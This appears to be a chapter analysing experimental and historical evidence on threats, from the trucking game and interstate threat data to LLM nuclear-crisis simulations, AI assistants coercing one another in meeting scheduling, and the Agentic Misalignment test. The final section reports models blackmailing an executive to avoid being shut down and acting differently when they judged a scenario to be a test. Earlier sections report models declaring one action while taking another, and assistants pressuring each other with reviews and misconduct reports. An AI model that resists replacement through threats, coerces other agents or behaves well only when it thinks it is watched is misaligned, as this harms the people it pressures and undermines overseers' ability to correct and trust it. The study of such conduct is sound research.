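In the surrogate-goal experiments, the prompts partly determined how readily language models gave in to threats. One prompt from Oesterheld and colleagues told the model never to give in to silly or non-credible threats and to "ALWAYS give in to highly effective threats". Other studies have let participants decide more for themselves. Each study tests only part of the theory, and some test a different part from the one they seem to test.

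### The trucking game

Nash's model predicts that threats change how two parties divide their gains, but not whether they agree. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss ran an early test of this kind of prediction in *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960). They had pairs of people run imaginary trucking companies. Each player earned a fixed sum per delivery, minus a charge for the time it took. Both companies' shortest routes shared a stretch of one-lane road, where trucks that met head-on were stuck until one backed up. Each player also had a private route so long that using it lost money. The pair did best by taking turns on the one-lane road.

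In some pairs, one player controlled a gate that could block the other from the short road, while in other pairs both players had a gate or neither did. Pairs without gates made a profit over the whole game, pairs with one gate lost money, and pairs with two gates lost about twice as much. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same order for a two-person bargaining experiment. Players had the most trouble agreeing when both could make threats and somewhat less when only one could. They maximized their payoffs only when neither could.

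These results conflict with Nash's model in two ways. First, the gates should have affected only who went first and how often, but they also reduced the players' joint earnings. Second, in Nash's model a target gains by having a threat of its own, as Bob did when he could damage Alice's property in return. But in the trucking game, a player without a gate who faced one with a gate lost less than players did when both had gates.

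However, the game is a poor test of threats alone, because closing a gate both sends a signal and does harm. Alice's threat harms Bob only if he refuses, but a closed gate delays the other truck at once. A player who closes it may be making a demand, retaliating for an earlier delay or just trying to get through first. The losses could therefore come from the harm itself rather than from making it conditional on refusal.

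The players also had to coordinate, since even two people who wanted to take turns had to settle who would go first. Shomer, Davis and Kelley studied the game as a coordination problem in a 1966 follow-up, *Threats and the Development of Coordination*. The money was also imaginary, so players could care more about not backing down than about their profits without losing real money. But the experiments on extortionate strategies used real money, and many participants still gave up earnings to punish an extortioner, so imaginary stakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

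### Threats between states

Historical threats involve real stakes, but they aren't randomly assigned. The political scientist Todd Sechser compiled a dataset of 210 compellent threats of military force between states from 1918 to 2001. A threat counts as a success if the target meets the demands, but not if the challenger has to take what it wants by force. By this standard, about four in ten threats succeeded.

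Challengers could fail that often even if they chose their demands sensibly. Alice's most profitable demand failed almost half the time when only Bob knew how badly the damage would hurt him. Nobody recorded what each government privately believed, so the dataset can't show whether private information caused the failures.

More surprisingly, strong states often fail to coerce weak ones. Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that this happens because a strong challenger can easily return with another demand, so the target has more to fear from giving in. Suppose Alice becomes strong enough to do $200 of damage to Bob instead of $100, but her strength also makes him expect her to demand another $170 after he pays her $40. Giving in would then cost him $210, so he prefers the damage.

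Another explanation is that the record leaves out a strong state's easiest successes. Suppose a strong state wants something from its neighbours in 100 disputes. In 60, the neighbour gives way as soon as it learns what the strong state wants, so there is no explicit threat to record. The strong state makes threats in the other 40, and the neighbour gives in 16 times. The strong state has got its way in 76 disputes, but its recorded success rate is 40 percent.

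Now suppose a weak state has 100 disputes with neighbours, none of whom give in without a threat. It makes threats only in the 20 disputes where it has the best chance, and succeeds in 10. Its recorded success rate is 50 percent, although it got its way in only 10 of the 100 disputes. Comparing the recorded rates would suggest that weakness helps. Sechser's explanation may still be right, but the success rates alone can't establish it.

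Selection also limits what the overall rate means. A target known to refuse may receive no threats, so the dataset can miss the cases where refusing works best. It records how often targets gave in to the threats that challengers chose to make, but not how many threats the targets' reputations prevented.

### Simulated nuclear crises

A simulation records every threat, including those that a cautious government would never have made. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

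On every turn, each model publicly declared an intended action and privately chose its actual one. It had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides chose at the same time, and each saw the other's declaration and action only afterwards. The study therefore provides evidence on whether agents do what they say and how opponents respond to threats.

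Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's, although Payne found that GPT-5.2 often failed to back its threats with action.

The 27 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. The measure also treats some successful threats as failures. If Alice warns Bob not to take her customer and he carries on as before without doing so, her deterrent threat has worked, but Payne's measure would count it as a failure because Bob's behaviour did not become milder. The figure is better evidence about compellence, where the target has to change course.

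The count of 285 threats is also weak evidence of how often models threaten of their own accord, since the format called for a conditional statement of resolve on every turn. Payne doesn't report how many of the threats the models carried out. The closest measure is how often their actions roughly matched what they had declared, which was 75 percent of the time for GPT-5.2, 72 percent for Claude and 50 percent for Gemini. Claude was reliable at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it exceeded its declared action in 60 to 70 percent of cases. A target that had learned to trust Claude's declarations at low levels would have been badly prepared for its actions at higher ones.

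Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 percent of choices). Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, calls this perhaps the most alarming result.

The rules of the game explain at least part of this behavior. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. The scenarios added to the pressure. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A model that never conceded in this game might do so under different rules.

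Under this scoring, escalating could win territory whether or not the opponent gave way, so the models' threats were often closer to those of the spiteful Alice, which Schelling would call warnings. An opponent also had good reason to doubt that complying would spare it the harm, because conceding would have widened the gap that the other side gained from.

Two features of the simulation resemble mechanisms from the theory more closely. The first is an accident rule. When a model took a nuclear-level action, even a display of nuclear readiness, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. This is a kind of brinkmanship, since each step raised a danger that neither side fully controlled. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of games. Accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's less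 extreme nuclear actions into all-out nuclear war.

The danger rarely persuaded anyone to back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. Payne reports two different figures for actual use of a nuclear weapon, 18 percent and 14 percent, and the lower one is based on only 28 cases. In this game, losing territory meant defeat and nobody died in the explosions, so giving in may not have been worthwhile even when the risk was large.

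The second feature is reputation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions usually matched its stated intentions, but those intentions were restrained. Its opponents learned that they could safely press further, and it lost all four of these games against other models. It won six of the eight games against other models that had a deadline. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack while Gemini was still predicting a conventional attack.

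A deadline is similar to the last town in the chain-store game, since a restrained player could stop holding back once its opponent had no turn left in which to retaliate. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the two in which the leader's survival was at stake, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

Payne had no human players to compare with the models, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games, while no government has used one in war since 1945. Real leaders have reasons for restraint that the simulation left out, although Payne adds that few historical crises have been severe enough to test that restraint.

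He also cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) on how people judge nuclear threats backed by automated systems. Such threats may be more credible because they leave humans less control, which is the same reason Alice hired a contractor.

### Two assistants schedule a meeting

The effect of coercion on a bargain is easier to see in a more ordinary setting. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI assistants negotiate the time of a one-hour meeting between two team leads, here called Alice and Bob. Neither assistant had authority over the other, and each saw only its own team lead's calendar. Of the eight possible times, Alice's favourite clashed with something important in Bob's calendar and Bob's favourite clashed with something in hers, but one time was acceptable to both.

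The researchers scored each result by how well it suited Alice. Her favourite time scored 1, any other time when she was free scored 0.5, and a time when she was already booked scored 0, as did failing to agree.

When both assistants were told to negotiate honestly, they nearly always compromised. Alice got an acceptable time in 96.8 percent of runs and her favourite in 2.7 percent, and every negotiation ended in a deal. In the coercion runs, her assistant was told to put pressure on Bob's, and it could file a lasting negative review of Bob or report his assistant for misconduct. Alice then got her favourite time in 53.5 percent of runs, but 44.7 percent ended without a deal. Her average score rose only slightly, from 0.511 to 0.544.

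If we score Bob's side in the same way, he got 0.5 from the usual compromise and 0 from either Alice's favourite time or a failed negotiation. Under coercion he therefore lost almost everything he would have gained from the meeting, while Alice gained very little on average.

The average is small, but the results differed widely between targets. Alice's assistant could get 0.5 by compromising, so holding out for 1 gives a higher average score only if Bob's assistant gives in more than half the time. The table shows how often each of the three models playing Bob's assistant gave in. The scores are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded shares.

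| Bob's assistant | Alice gets her favourite time | No deal | Alice's score without coercion | Alice's score with coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 79% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 73% | 26% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 13% | 83% | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Coercion raised Alice's score against the first two models and lowered it against the third. Across all 18 pairings of a coercing model with a target model, it raised her score in nine and lowered it in seven. This fits the theory's central claim that a threat's value depends on how likely the target is to give in. A threatener that could tell the targets apart would coerce the first two and compromise with the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

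The experiment doesn't show that such a threatener would leave Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, because the coercing assistants had no choice. Their instructions forbade them to concede, suggest another time or argue about the merits. They were like the Alice who threatens regardless of how Bob will respond, so refusing couldn't deter them. Refusing let Bob keep an hour he needed for something else but left him without a meeting.

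The ban on conceding makes it hard to separate the effect of the threats from the effect of stubbornness. Some of the coercing models rarely made threats. Across all the settings in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240, yet the 53.5 percent includes both models' scheduling runs. In another set of runs, Alice's assistant was told to hold out for her favourite time using honest persuasion and had no means of imposing costs. It got that time in 36.3 percent of runs, and 34.9 percent ended without a deal.

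The gap between 36.3 and 53.5 percent doesn't measure the effect of threats either, because the persuading assistants could concede and often did. A better comparison would be with an assistant that could neither concede nor threaten. If it did as well as the coercing one, the gap would come from commitment to a demand, as in the game where Alice and Bob each try to claim $70 of $100.

The turn limits also differed because a set-up error capped the coercion runs at eight messages instead of twelve. Every coercion run without a deal had reached that limit. Some would probably have ended in agreement with more time, so 44.7 percent is an upper bound on how often coercion prevents a deal. Since the coercing assistant almost never conceded, most of those late agreements would have been at Alice's favourite time. Smith and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of coercion's effect as a minimum.

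It is also unclear how much the penalties mattered to the target. If Bob's assistant can't get a review withdrawn, it has no reason to comply after Alice's assistant files it, unless it expects more to follow. A misconduct report might get Bob's assistant suspended, but a model may not act as though that matters. Smith and colleagues argue that AI agents don't need to suffer to respond to threats, since they have tasks to complete and tools they depend on. That is enough for the formal theory, which defines a payoff as whatever guides the agent's choice, but the experiment didn't measure those payoffs.

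In the study's other main settings, where one agent had to approve another's work, coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than deception or persuasion. None of this evidence shows whether a target distinguishes a threat from a hard bargain. Karbing, Torr and Hammond address that question in *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers*, which Smith and colleagues list as forthcoming.

### Blackmail without instructions

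The scheduling assistants made threats because somebody told them to. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether models would make threats without being told to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account. Each model could read in the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. It could then send emails itself.

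Many models wrote to the executive and threatened to expose his affair unless he cancelled the replacement. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. No instruction mentioned blackmail. The models devised a threat that could change the executive's decision by making it worse for him to go ahead with the replacement, which is the manipulation pattern.

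The test covers only the first move in the game. No executive decided whether to give in, and no model had to decide what to do after a refusal. A high rate of blackmail messages therefore does not show whether the threats were credible, which is the question that occupies most of the theory. If the executive refused and the replacement went ahead, exposing him would no longer save the model, so the model would have as little reason as Alice to carry out its threat.

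The researchers also designed the situation to leave the model few alternatives. They placed the secret and the planned replacement side by side in a small set of emails, and gave the model little time to act and no promising way to object. A model in a real office would see thousands of irrelevant messages and would usually have other people to contact. The rates therefore describe what these models did when blackmail was the obvious way to avoid being replaced, not the chance of blackmail in ordinary use.

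Some of the models may also have realised that the situation was invented. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The comparison isn't controlled, because whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have affected its choice. But it suggests that a model could make few threats in a test because it recognised the test. Smith and colleagues did not control for this in their own experiments, and point out that it could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might act more freely because nobody would really get hurt.

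The same doubt applies to the later Claude models' reluctance to threaten in the scheduling study. They seldom made threats even when instructed to coerce, whereas Claude Opus 4 had made them without such instructions in the blackmail test. But the scheduling assistants were trying to get someone else a more convenient meeting, while Claude Opus 4 was about to be replaced.
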